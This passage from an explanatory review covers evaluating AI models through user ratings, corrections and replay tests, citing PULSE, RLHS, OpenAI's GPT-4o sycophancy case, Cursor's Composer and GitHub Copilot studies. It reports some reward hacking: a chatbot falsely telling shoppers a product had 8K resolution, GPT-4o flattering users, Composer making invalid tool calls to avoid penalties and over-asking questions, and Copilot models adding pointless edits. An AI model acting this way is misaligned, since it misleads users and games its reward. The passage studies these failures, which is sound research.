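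When the user's next request adds new information, such as a Monday meeting, an evaluator who uses it as a reference for the previous output would penalise every model for not knowing something the user hadn't yet mentioned. Requests with no new information, such as "make it shorter", are fairer references because a better first answer might have made them unnecessary. But some of these requests ask for a further step, such as a translation, rather than a correction to the first answer.

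Even among requests with no new information, the best model missed 43%. All the predictors together matched 61% of requests, and nobody knows how many of the rest are predictable.

A single prediction has to cover every requirement in a request to count as a match. This is partly why GPT-6.1 Sol matched 66% of requests with one requirement but only 13% of those with three or more. For scoring outputs, it would make more sense to count the share of requirements each output meets, since an output that restores the warning but doesn't remove the duplicates is better than one that does neither.

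### Estimating the ratings that users didn't give

Ratings contain less information than corrections, but they are easier to average. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped working, the chat window showed a request for a rating of one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions (1,747 of more than 36,000), and the average rating was 4.07 stars.

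Their method, PULSE, estimates what users would have said about the rest. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 15 features of a session, such as the mood of the user's messages, how many she sent, and whether the agent pushed code to a shared repository. They then combined its predictions with the real ratings:

estimated mean = *Ȳ* + λ(*f̄*_unrated − *f̄*_rated)

*Ȳ* is the average of the real ratings, and each *f̄* is the average predicted rating for one group of sessions. The weight λ is larger when predictions follow real ratings more closely. Suppose users gave an average of 4.2 stars, while the model predicts 4.1 for the rated sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls to 4.2 + 0.5 × (3.7 − 4.1) = 4.0. If the model generally guesses too high or too low, subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's cancels that error.

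Chen and colleagues used this to compare agent versions that OpenHands randomly assigned to conversations. Users were about 6% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% more than with GPT-5. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3%. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven related benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven corresponding kinds of task. Some of those comparisons used as few as 35 ratings.

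They also report that PULSE made confidence intervals about 40% narrower than ratings alone. That is surprising because the best predictor's correlation with real ratings was only 0.29. In theory, a correlation that weak should narrow the intervals by about 4%, and a 40% reduction needs a correlation of about 0.8. This could be because the predictor had learned from some of the same ratings it was later compared with, and so matched them too closely. In that case, the true intervals would be wider, and some of the smaller differences might not be statistically significant.

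PULSE also can't correct for who chooses to rate. The formula assumes that rated sessions differ from unrated ones only by chance. In the example above, suppose the users who didn't rate would have given 3.2 stars on average, but their sessions resemble those that other people rated at 3.7. The estimate stays at 4.0 no matter how many unrated sessions the researchers add.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but an agent's behaviour can affect who stays to rate it. Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues interpret as people giving up earlier. If the most frustrated users left without rating, GPT-5's average is too high and its real disadvantage is larger than 8%. If users instead left without rating because they had got what they needed, the disadvantage is smaller.

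### Ratings before and after the consequences

Even a user who rates every output may rate them too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this with 200 participants and a shopping chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

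Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings that a simulated user gave right after the conversation. The other half used a chatbot trained on ratings that the simulated user gave after seeing the outcome of the purchase.

| Ratings used in training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit to the participant | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
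| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable product, the benefit is the lowest price at which one was available, divided by the price they paid. An evaluator who used only the first ratings would have judged the chatbots equally good. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings sometimes told customers that a product had 8K resolution when it didn't, and they were pleased until they learned the claim was false.

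Later ratings won't always make such a difference. The shoppers had no way to check the chatbot's claims, while a programmer can run the code before she rates it. Training on immediate ratings also rewarded the first chatbot for misleading people, so ratings might drop less for a model trained another way. But the experiment is a good reason to record when a user gave a rating and what she could have known by then.

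Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them by encouraging false beliefs or by making moral judgements and personal decisions for them.

The pattern changed when users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Those who had let it make a personal decision or moral judgement gave fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote. But users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still gave more thumbs-ups than average, so waiting for the consequences before collecting ratings only helps if users recognise those consequences.

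The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence from the shopping experiment. Sharma and colleagues often identified the harmful decisions by the regret users expressed in the conversation, and users who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. Anthropic also notes that people tend to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad, so the sample probably contains too many of both.

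### Training models on user responses

Small errors in a rating become more serious when developers train a model to maximise it. OpenAI described one such case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After an April 2025 update, GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

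Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. It then promised to test for flattery, to give more weight to what testers notice in conversation, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics are good. The users' approval in the trial could not have revealed the problem, because the same kind of judgement had helped cause it.

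Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, almost continuously on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. In a randomised comparison, the training made edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, made dissatisfied replies 3.13% less likely and cut delays by 10.3%.

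These gains are encouraging, but retention and replies are probably close to what the training rewards. Composer could improve on both by writing better code or by making the code's faults harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, and they describe two cases where it failed.

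Composer edits files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to a vague request, and asking the "simplify this" developer about her warning would have spared her a repair. But under this reward, Composer never had a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that share separately, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

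Composer now usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so that users respond less often but to a finished piece of work. That should produce clearer feedback on whether the work does what the user asked. Users will also have more code to check before they reply.

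## Experiments on how an AI draft changes the final text

Logs don't record the unaided version, *S_t(∅)*, but experiments can estimate it by showing a draft to some people and withholding it from others. If people are assigned at random, the texts from the group without a draft show what people write on average without help. Most of these experiments use ordinary text, and the draft may be a full translation or just the next few words of an essay.

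### Doctors' replies to patients

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists answered simulated messages from patients. They first wrote replies as they normally would, then edited drafts by GPT-4, a leading model at the time, until they considered the drafts fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages at each stage.

| | Doctors' own replies | GPT-4's drafts | Edited drafts |
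|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between doctors on content (kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. The drafts had more patient education, self-care advice and contingency plans than the doctors' own replies. They less often included instructions to come in for an examination or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. The edited replies did not differ measurably from the drafts in their mix of content.

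A busy doctor might be glad to send 160 words that she would never have had time to type. But telling a patient to come in takes only a few words, so saved effort is a poor explanation for leaving that advice out. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to express their own.

Evaluators usually take agreement between experts as a sign that a reference answer is reliable. These doctors probably agreed more because they started from the same text, and they could have agreed just as easily on a mistake in it.

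Six doctors are a small sample, and they all wrote their own replies first, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low adoption of AI drafts in real-world pilots and an almost universal need for edits.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at one hospital used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft used 86% of it in their reply. The 86% figure doesn't measure anchoring, because clinicians chose which drafts to use and probably picked the ones they already agreed with.

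### Errors that people leave in place

An unedited output would make a good reference if people reliably corrected mistakes. Researchers can test whether people do so by planting mistakes for them to find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

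| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists must have trusted the suggestion too much or doubted their own reading, since choosing a different rating took no more work than choosing the suggested one. People can therefore be satisfied with a wrong output even when it would be easy to change.

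We can use these figures to estimate how well acceptance indicates that a suggestion was correct. Suppose that every time an inexperienced radiologist gave a wrong rating after one of the 12 wrong suggestions, she had copied the suggestion. She would then have accepted about 22 of the 28 correct suggestions and 10 of the 12 wrong ones. About 30% of the suggestions she accepted would be wrong, the same share as among all 40, so her acceptance would be no evidence that a suggestion was correct. For a very experienced radiologist, 22% of the accepted suggestions would be wrong. If some of the wrong ratings differed from the suggestion, acceptance would be slightly better evidence.

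The experiment used a simulated product that began with an unusually convenient run of correct answers, and it tested ratings, which are much simpler than drafts. But people also leave errors in longer texts that they have been asked to correct. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave French machine translations of English research abstracts to a group of 16 experts in language technology, the subject of the abstracts, and a group of four translators and linguists. Both groups had to make the text good enough for a French journal. The researchers then marked the errors in 24 texts that both groups had edited.

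| What the editor did | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed a machine error but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left a machine error untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Replaced correct text with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Replaced correct text with an error | 33 | 26 |

The experts left 19% of the machine's errors untouched, compared with 37% for the translators. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have lacked the specialist knowledge to spot some errors, or may have followed the professional habit of making only necessary changes. Some of the errors were trivial. The study included only four translators, so the difference may not hold for translators in general.

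Of the experts' 417 changes, 24% replaced correct text with an acceptable alternative, and another 8% made correct text wrong. Counting every change as a correction would therefore have overstated the number of mistakes in the original.

### How translators' corrections became a score

Translation researchers have used human corrections to score machines for two decades. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced the translation edit rate, which measures how much editing it would take to turn an output into a reference translation. In the human-targeted version, HTER, the reference is a person's correction of that same output:

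HTER = (words inserted + words deleted + words replaced + phrases moved) / words in the corrected version

One machine translation of a sentence about schizophrenia began "Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée". The system had translated "train of thought" literally, using the French word for a railway train. A translator changed the opening to "Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée". She replaced four words, and her version has 11, so the HTER is 4/11, or 0.36.

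Snover and colleagues found that HTER matched human judgements better than BLEU did. One advantage of HTER is that each system has its own reference, so an output isn't penalised for differing from some other valid translation. This advantage is lost if an evaluator reuses the correction of one system's output to score a second system. For example, the second system might begin the sentence with "Ces derniers peuvent" and otherwise match the translator's correction exactly. Its output is also good French and needs no correction, so its own HTER would be 0, but it scores 2/11, or 0.18, against the correction of the first system's output.

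HTER also depends on who makes the corrections. Translators changed DeepL's output by an average of 7.1% and that of another system, eTranslation, by 10.6%. Minder and colleagues' experts changed DeepL's output by 13.8%. An evaluator who compared only the experts' edits of DeepL with the translators' edits of eTranslation would conclude that eTranslation was better, although it came last when the researchers marked errors by hand. The two groups didn't edit all the same abstracts, but the researchers also found that translators generally edited less and missed more errors.

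*DivEMT* (2022) reports that translations from English generally needed more editing when the target language was less closely related to English or had more complex word forms. How much AI-written code users keep is also hard to interpret, because a low edit rate can mean that the assistant is good or that its users are less demanding.

### Better translations that still resemble the machine's

Green, Heer and Manning (2013) made the clearest comparison of people working with and without a draft, in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*. They hired 16 professional translators in each of three languages, Arabic, French and German. Each translator worked on the same 27 English sentences, translating some from scratch and the others by correcting a suggestion from Google Translate. The sentences that came with a suggestion were chosen at random. No translator saw a sentence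 twice, because the first attempt would have influenced the second.

Crowd workers then compared the translations of each sentence in pairs. In all three languages, translators worked faster with a suggestion and their translations ranked higher, though the evidence for better quality was weaker in German than in the other two languages. Green and colleagues report significance tests but not the size of each gain.

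The edited translations were also closer to Google's version than the unaided ones were. Translators were randomly assigned to see a suggestion or not, so the suggestion must have caused this difference. The edited translations differed from both Google's version and the unaided translations, but they kept enough of Google's wording to be closer to it on average.

A machine draft also affects general features of the final text's language. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared edited machine translations with unaided human ones in three collections of text. One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Edited translations had 1.2% to 4.8% less variety than unaided ones across all six comparisons. The unedited machine translations had even less, at 2.9% to 10.9% below the unaided ones.

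We can calculate how much of the missing variety the editors restored in most of these comparisons. From English to French, machine output was 6.0% less varied than unaided translation, and editing cut the gap to 1.2%. From German to English, editing only cut the gap from 2.9% to 2.1%. The edited texts also usually followed the source language's grammatical patterns more closely than unaided translations did.

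These differences could have other causes. In one collection, professionals edited the machine's output, but some of the unaided translators may have been volunteers. In another, the unaided translators worked from a Czech original, while the machine worked from a translation of it. The third collection, of Chinese news, avoids both problems, and its edited translations were 4.8% less varied than the unaided ones.

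The traces are also subtle. In an earlier study that Toral reviews, neither translation students nor a computer program could distinguish edited machine translations from unaided human ones. But an automatic similarity score adds up small matches that no reader would notice, so it could still favour the system that wrote the draft.

Neither Green and colleagues nor Toral scored a rival system against the edited translations, so their results don't reveal how large this advantage is. A researcher could measure it by having people correct the outputs of two systems, then scoring both systems against both sets of corrections. In this invented example, a higher score means greater similarity:

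| Reference | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected versions of A's outputs | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Corrected versions of B's outputs | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Systems A and B each score higher than the other when the references are corrected versions of their own drafts, A by 0.15 and B by 0.05. If both gain equally from having written the draft, that gain is 0.10, and A would lead by 0.05 without it. An evaluator who had only the corrected versions of B's drafts would wrongly choose B.

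### Suggestions that change style and opinions

Even short suggestions can influence how people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth asked a boss for leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept or ignore.

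The researchers measured similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, a small to moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the request for leave, which contains few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

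Indian writers moved further towards the Americans' unaided style than the Americans moved towards theirs. The Indian writers' descriptions also became more generic. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, with AI suggestions, wrote about family gatherings and "joyous celebrations".

The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, even though each text appears in many pairs. The experiment also can't show what any one person would have written without suggestions. For example, three of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, and none of those without suggestions did. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, which may have influenced those three, but they may also just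 like sushi.

The Indian participants changed or deleted an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, slightly more often than the Americans, but their writing still became more American on average. If an evaluator had used their final texts as references, a model that writes like GPT-4o would probably have had an advantage.

Suggestions may even affect what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

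This makes it harder to correct for the draft's influence by asking users whether the final text is what they wanted. They may sincerely say yes because the draft has changed their view. The survey came straight after the writing task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

### When the draft is an improvement

Movement towards a draft is sometimes an improvement. Green and colleagues' translators did better work with suggestions, and an evaluator who used only unaided translations as references would have missed that improvement. The oncologists said that the draft made them more efficient in 77% of cases, and some of the information it added may have been what they would have told patients with more time.

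The same could happen with code. The developer who asked for "simplify this" might see a neat way to combine two conditions, realise it is better than what she had in mind, and keep it. Her final code would then be closer to what she would endorse on reflection than what she would have written alone.

A draft may improve some aspects of a text but not others. In a study of software manuals by Fiederer and O'Brien, which Toral reviews, readers rated edited machine translations higher for accuracy but unaided translations higher for style. When they had to choose a favourite, they chose an unaided translation 63% of the time.

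An excellent final text may still be an unfair reference. A translator might turn a machine's suggestion into a better sentence than she would have written unaided, but a different suggestion could have led her to an equally good sentence with other words. The sentence she wrote is good evidence that the suggestion helped, but not that a system which would have produced the other sentence is worse. Evaluators therefore need to ask separately whether the draft improved the final text and whether it made that text resemble one system's output more than another's.

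### Telling learning from anchoring

Researchers can measure the pull of a draft by giving different drafts to similar people who have the same task. If the drafts and final versions can be placed on a numerical scale, then

pull = (average final version after draft 2 − average final version after draft 1) / (draft 2 − draft 1)

The pull is 0 if people reach the same result from either draft, and 1 if they leave both drafts as they are. In the earlier example about comments in code, drafts at 0 and 20 led to final versions at 5 and 15. The drafts were 20 apart and the final versions 10 apart, so the pull is 10/20, or 0.5, and all of it comes from the effort of editing.

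The formula doesn't show why people stayed close to the draft. Further measurements would help determine whether the draft taught them something or merely anchored them.

| Measurement | If the draft taught the user something | If it anchored her |
|---|---|---|
| She lists her requirements before she sees the draft | The final version meets them and adds something useful | The final version omits some of them, and she doesn't notice |
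| The draft contains a mistake that nobody could want | She removes it | It survives |
| People who never saw the draft compare the edited version with an unaided one, without knowing which is which | They prefer the edited version | They have no preference, or prefer the unaided version |
| She does a similar task later without AI | She chooses the new approach again | She goes back to her own approach |

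None of these is decisive alone. Writing down requirements may make a user check the draft more carefully than usual. She may also repeat the new approach out of habit, or because the draft changed her taste. Comparison by outsiders protects best against the kind of influence Jakesch and colleagues found, but outsiders may not know what she needed. For code, they could at least run both versions and see which works.

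To find out how much of a draft's influence on the final text comes from the effort of editing, a researcher could make the draft easier to change, for example by adding a button that replaces it with a different solution. If the final versions from different drafts then became much more alike, the effort of editing had probably been keeping them different.

### How far these results apply to code

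Programmers can run their code, so a planted error that crashes the program will survive less often than a wrong mammogram rating, which the radiologists had no way to test. Problems that don't show up when the code runs, such as the missing warning or a security flaw, are easier to miss.

The results on style probably apply more directly, since programmers can choose between names and structures just as translators can between several good words. Most of these differences would affect scores based on text similarity but not tests that check only what the code does.

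AI drafts may also influence the final text more in code, because they are longer. Green and colleagues' translators corrected one sentence at a time, and the doctors edited fewer than 200 words. A coding agent can change hundreds of lines across several files, and few developers would rewrite all of them to suit their own taste. Current models also make fewer errors than the models in most of these experiments, so keeping their work does less harm on average. But developers may stop checking after a long run of good outputs. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to produce the same effect.

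Researchers could measure how much an AI draft influences the final code by giving developers the same real tasks with drafts from two different models, or with no draft. The group without drafts would be the most valuable and probably the hardest to recruit, since many developers no longer want to work without an assistant. Google's code review team avoided the problem by taking its test edits from reviews done without AI help, but such edits will become rarer as more programmers use AI.

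## Scoring outputs the user never saw and testing the scores in live products

Before releasing a new model, a company can run it on requests from its logs and score it by what happened after the old model's output. This is called replay evaluation. But users never saw the new output. For example, the log for "simplify this" contains only the developer's reaction to the old model's four-line function.

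Her reaction applies directly only if the new model writes the same four lines, and then the request can't show which model is better. If the new model writes something else, the evaluator has to guess what she would have done. The evaluator can compare the new output with her later code or have an LLM predict her reaction.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) compares an LLM's predictions with live results. Copilot suggests edits while a developer types, and she can accept, dismiss or ignore them. She doesn't write a request, so the right answer is whatever edit she wants next, which is sometimes none. The teams were replacing three models: one that completed code at the cursor, one that edited nearby lines and one that edited distant lines. In the first phase they merged the two editing models, and in the second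 they added completion.

### Playing back an editing session

The teams have recordings of developers' workspaces. A program plays a recording back to a chosen moment, restoring the files, recent edits and cursor position, and then builds the prompt that the new model would have received. Because the program starts from the workspace rather than an old prompt, the teams can reuse a recording after they change the prompt's format.

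For the Simulation Tests benchmark, people labelled possible suggestions at each moment as good (1 point), acceptable (0.1) or bad (0). A new suggestion that matches a labelled one gets the same score, and an LLM judge scores the others, using the labelled suggestions as examples. The labels reflect the team's opinion of what developers want.

Pseudo-Online Evaluation (POE) uses developers' recorded reactions to an earlier model's suggestions. Its data is divided equally among moments when the developer accepted the suggestion, moments when she rejected it, and moments when there was no edit. An LLM judge assesses a new suggestion in light of the earlier one and its outcome. How much the outcome helps depends on how similar the two suggestions are, as this invented example shows.

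| What happened before | New suggestion | What the judge can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rejected an edit that dropped her warning | The same edit | She would probably reject it again |
| The developer rejected an edit that dropped her warning | An edit that keeps the warning | She would accept it if the warning was her reason, but she may not have wanted any edit at that moment |
| The developer accepted an edit | Nothing | The new model has probably missed a useful suggestion |
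| The earlier model suggested nothing | Any edit | There is no reaction to go by, so the judge relies on its own opinion |

The more a new model differs from the old one, the more its score depends on the judge's assessment. Replay is therefore less reliable for large changes to a model than for small ones, and large changes are also harder to predict by other means.

The teams divide the share of suggestions the judge predicts users will accept by the share it predicts they will reject. For nine candidates from the first phase, the median acceptance rate was 34.4%, the median rejection rate was 23.0%, and the median ratio was 1.49. These rates don't predict live rates, because the three sets are the same size by design. In one live test, users of the existing system dismissed only 2.4% of the suggestions that appeared as grey "ghost text" and 6.9% of the others.

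POE also measures whether a model stays silent at the right times. The final model from the first phase was 2.23 times as likely to suggest nothing where users had rejected the earlier suggestion as where they had accepted it. The ratio was 1.59 before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

Replay let the teams spot signs of a faulty reward with little effort. They had given models a bonus for suggesting several edits at once, and some models learned to add pointless ones, such as trivial comments. Nine candidates trained with the bonus had a median POE acceptance rate of 30.7%, compared with 34.4% for the nine trained without it. The two groups also differed in other ways, but the teams still dropped the bonus.

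A more serious problem is that the teams used the same POE samples to refine the LLM grader that rewarded models during training and to test those models. They had an AI agent compare the grader's verdicts with users' recorded reactions and rewrite the grader's instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader made 8.4% fewer false rejections and 1.1% fewer false approvals on those samples. The teams acknowledge that the trained models' scores may not be independent of the grader's development. The leak is indirect, since the samples shaped only the grader's instructions, but testing on new recordings would have avoided it.

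### Counting the characters that users keep

The teams also ran tests in the live product, randomly assigning users to the existing system or a new one, usually for at least a week. They counted how many suggestions each user saw, accepted, dismissed and ignored. They also measured accepted and retained characters, the average number of characters that a user accepted and had not undone 30 seconds or 5 minutes later. They capped each user's total at 35,000, which stops a few very active users from dominating the average.

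GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains why the company wanted such a measure. It had originally designed Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate, and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Counting characters gives longer suggestions more credit, but it can give them too much. In this invented example, users accept ten suggestions from each of two models:

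| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in each suggestion | 40 | 100 |
| Share of characters that users keep | 90% | 60% |
| Accepted and retained characters | 360 | 600 |
| Characters that users delete | 40 | 400 |

Model B has the better score, although its users delete ten times as much. If its extra text were harmless comments that nobody bothered to remove, even the share kept would look good. This is a realistic worry, because an early version of GitHub's completion model learned during reinforcement learning to write longer completions with too many comments. GitHub also presents a 20% rise in accepted and retained characters as more of each suggestion staying in the final code, but longer suggestions could produce the same rise without any change in the share that users keep. Measuring that share directly, as Cursor's Keep Rate does, avoids this problem.

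Still, longer suggestions raise the number of retained characters only if people accept them. In the second phase, the Microsoft teams suspected that some suggestions were too short and trained the model to write more complete ones. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters in an offline test, but five later candidates had significantly fewer retained characters after 5 minutes than the existing system.

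The measure can also reveal a real loss. The merged editing model had passed 92% of single-line completion tests offline, but when the teams removed the separate completion model and relied on the merged model alone, accepted suggestions fell by 22% and retained characters at 30 seconds fell by 19%.

### How replay scores compared with live results

The teams completed randomised tests of 20 candidates, so they could check whether the offline scores had ranked them correctly. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures give the same order, −1 if they give opposite orders, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each cell below gives the first phase, then the second.

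| Offline score | Dismissed suggestions | Retained characters at 30 seconds | Retained characters at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE acceptance-to-rejection ratio | −0.71, −0.45 | 0.06, −0.55 | 0.10, −0.24 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | 0.84, 0.60 | – | – |
| Multi-line completion tests | – | 0.07, 0.30 | 0.22, 0.36 |

Candidates with a better POE ratio tended to get fewer dismissals in both phases. But the ratio had almost no relation to retained characters in the first phase, and in the second, candidates with better ratios tended to have fewer retained characters. One possible reason is that a model that suggests less code annoys people less but also gives them less to keep.

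The result for Simulation Tests is stranger, because candidates with higher scores got more dismissals. They also tended to show more suggestions, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.65. A model that suggests edits more often will probably produce more of the edits the benchmark lists, and will also interrupt people more.

These correlations are very uncertain, because each rests on only 8 to 10 experiments. For the POE ratio and dismissals, the 95% interval runs from −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the second. With so few experiments, unrelated measures would have a correlation of about 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. The teams show more than 30 correlations, so we should expect one or two that strong by chance. None is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

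The correlations may understate how well replay separates good models from bad ones, because the worst models are missing from the comparison. Models that did badly offline never reached a live test, and the teams left out four candidates whose live tests they had stopped early, mostly because of clear regressions. The experiments also ran at different times and with different versions of the editor.

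The Microsoft teams call these results exploratory and do not claim that POE can predict live results. A better test would be to record POE's ranking of several new candidates in advance, then run all of them live, including some with poor scores. For now, a team could reasonably use POE to decide which models to test first, but not which one to release.

### The same model with fewer dismissals

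The teams ran an experiment that shows how misleading it can be to treat a rejection as evidence against the suggestion, as POE does. In the new version of Copilot, a suggestion that the developer ignored could reappear as an edit to nearby code after she moved the cursor. The teams changed the editor so that it no longer showed ignored suggestions again, and compared users with and without this change. Both groups had the same model.

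Dismissals fell by 22.40%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 31%. Accepted suggestions and retained characters did not change significantly. Many of the dismissals had therefore depended on how the editor displayed the suggestions. A developer might ignore a good suggestion because she is busy with another line, then dismiss it when it reappears and gets in her way. In a replay test based on such logs, a judge could mark down a new model for making the same suggestion.

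The display also changed the conclusion about the final model. The teams tested the model alone in one experiment and with four changes to the editor software, including the one above, in another. Both experiments used the previous pair of models for comparison.

| | New model alone | New model with software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% | −10.06% |
| Retained characters at 30 seconds | −13.27% | −3.25% (not significant) |
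| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% (not significant) | +4.43% (not significant) |

A replay test that scores only what the model writes would give both versions the same result, although one increased dismissals and the other reduced them. The two columns come from different users and different periods, so the experiment with a fixed model is better evidence of the display's effect. The 10.06% drop is one of 12 measures and would not be significant after correcting for that number. The teams also chose this model partly because it had done well in the same experiment, and choosing a model this way tends to exaggerate the size of its effect.

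Acceptance also depends on how quickly suggestions appear. When the teams switched to an older version of a technique that speeds up the model, suggestions took 11% longer and users accepted 8% fewer of them. Users also saw 8% fewer suggestions, probably because they kept typing before some were ready. The missing acceptances lower the model's score even when developers never saw the suggestions and so couldn't judge them.

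An evaluator can reduce this problem by recording what was on the screen, how long it was there, and whether the developer had seen the same suggestion before. The judge could then give less weight to dismissals made within a fraction of a second and to dismissals of repeated suggestions. The reason for any other dismissal would still be a guess.

### Asking a simulated user

An LLM can also play the user and reply to an output that the real user never saw. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, used such replies to train an assistant that writes a draft, predicts how the user will respond, and revises the draft before showing it if it predicts a complaint. Training it to make these predictions requires a reply to every draft, but the user replies only to the one she sees. After each conversation, the researchers therefore had a simulated user reply to each discarded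 draft. They call these counterfactual replies.

The method seems to help. The assistant solved 79.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its programs passed 51.1% of unit tests, compared with 48.9%, though that difference is within the margin of error. On coding tasks, the word overlap between its predicted replies and the actual ones rose from 14% to 44% during training. But the actual replies came from the simulated user, so the assistant may have learned how another language model writes complaints.

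The simulated user can give useful replies because the researchers tell it what the assistant doesn't know. On coding tasks, it has the full requirements, while the assistant gets only a partial description. For "simplify this", the equivalent would be a note that the warning must stay. Real logs contain no such note. An evaluator could try to reconstruct one from the developer's later code, but any mistakes in it would carry over into the simulated reply. If the developer kept the four lines because she never noticed the missing warning, a simulated user based on her final code would approve of them too.

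The counterfactual replies also differ slightly from what a real user would say. When the simulated user replies to a discarded draft, it can see the earlier drafts from the same round and the assistant's predictions about them. That suits training, because the assistant has the same information when it makes its prediction. A real user would see only one draft and might miss a problem mentioned in the earlier predictions. Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a study with human users.

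### What would make a simulated user trustworthy

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of 451 people with that of 31 LLMs simulating users. The people played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, such as booking a flight or returning an order, and dealt with the same AI agent that simulated users normally face.

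For each kind of behaviour, they scored the similarity as

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

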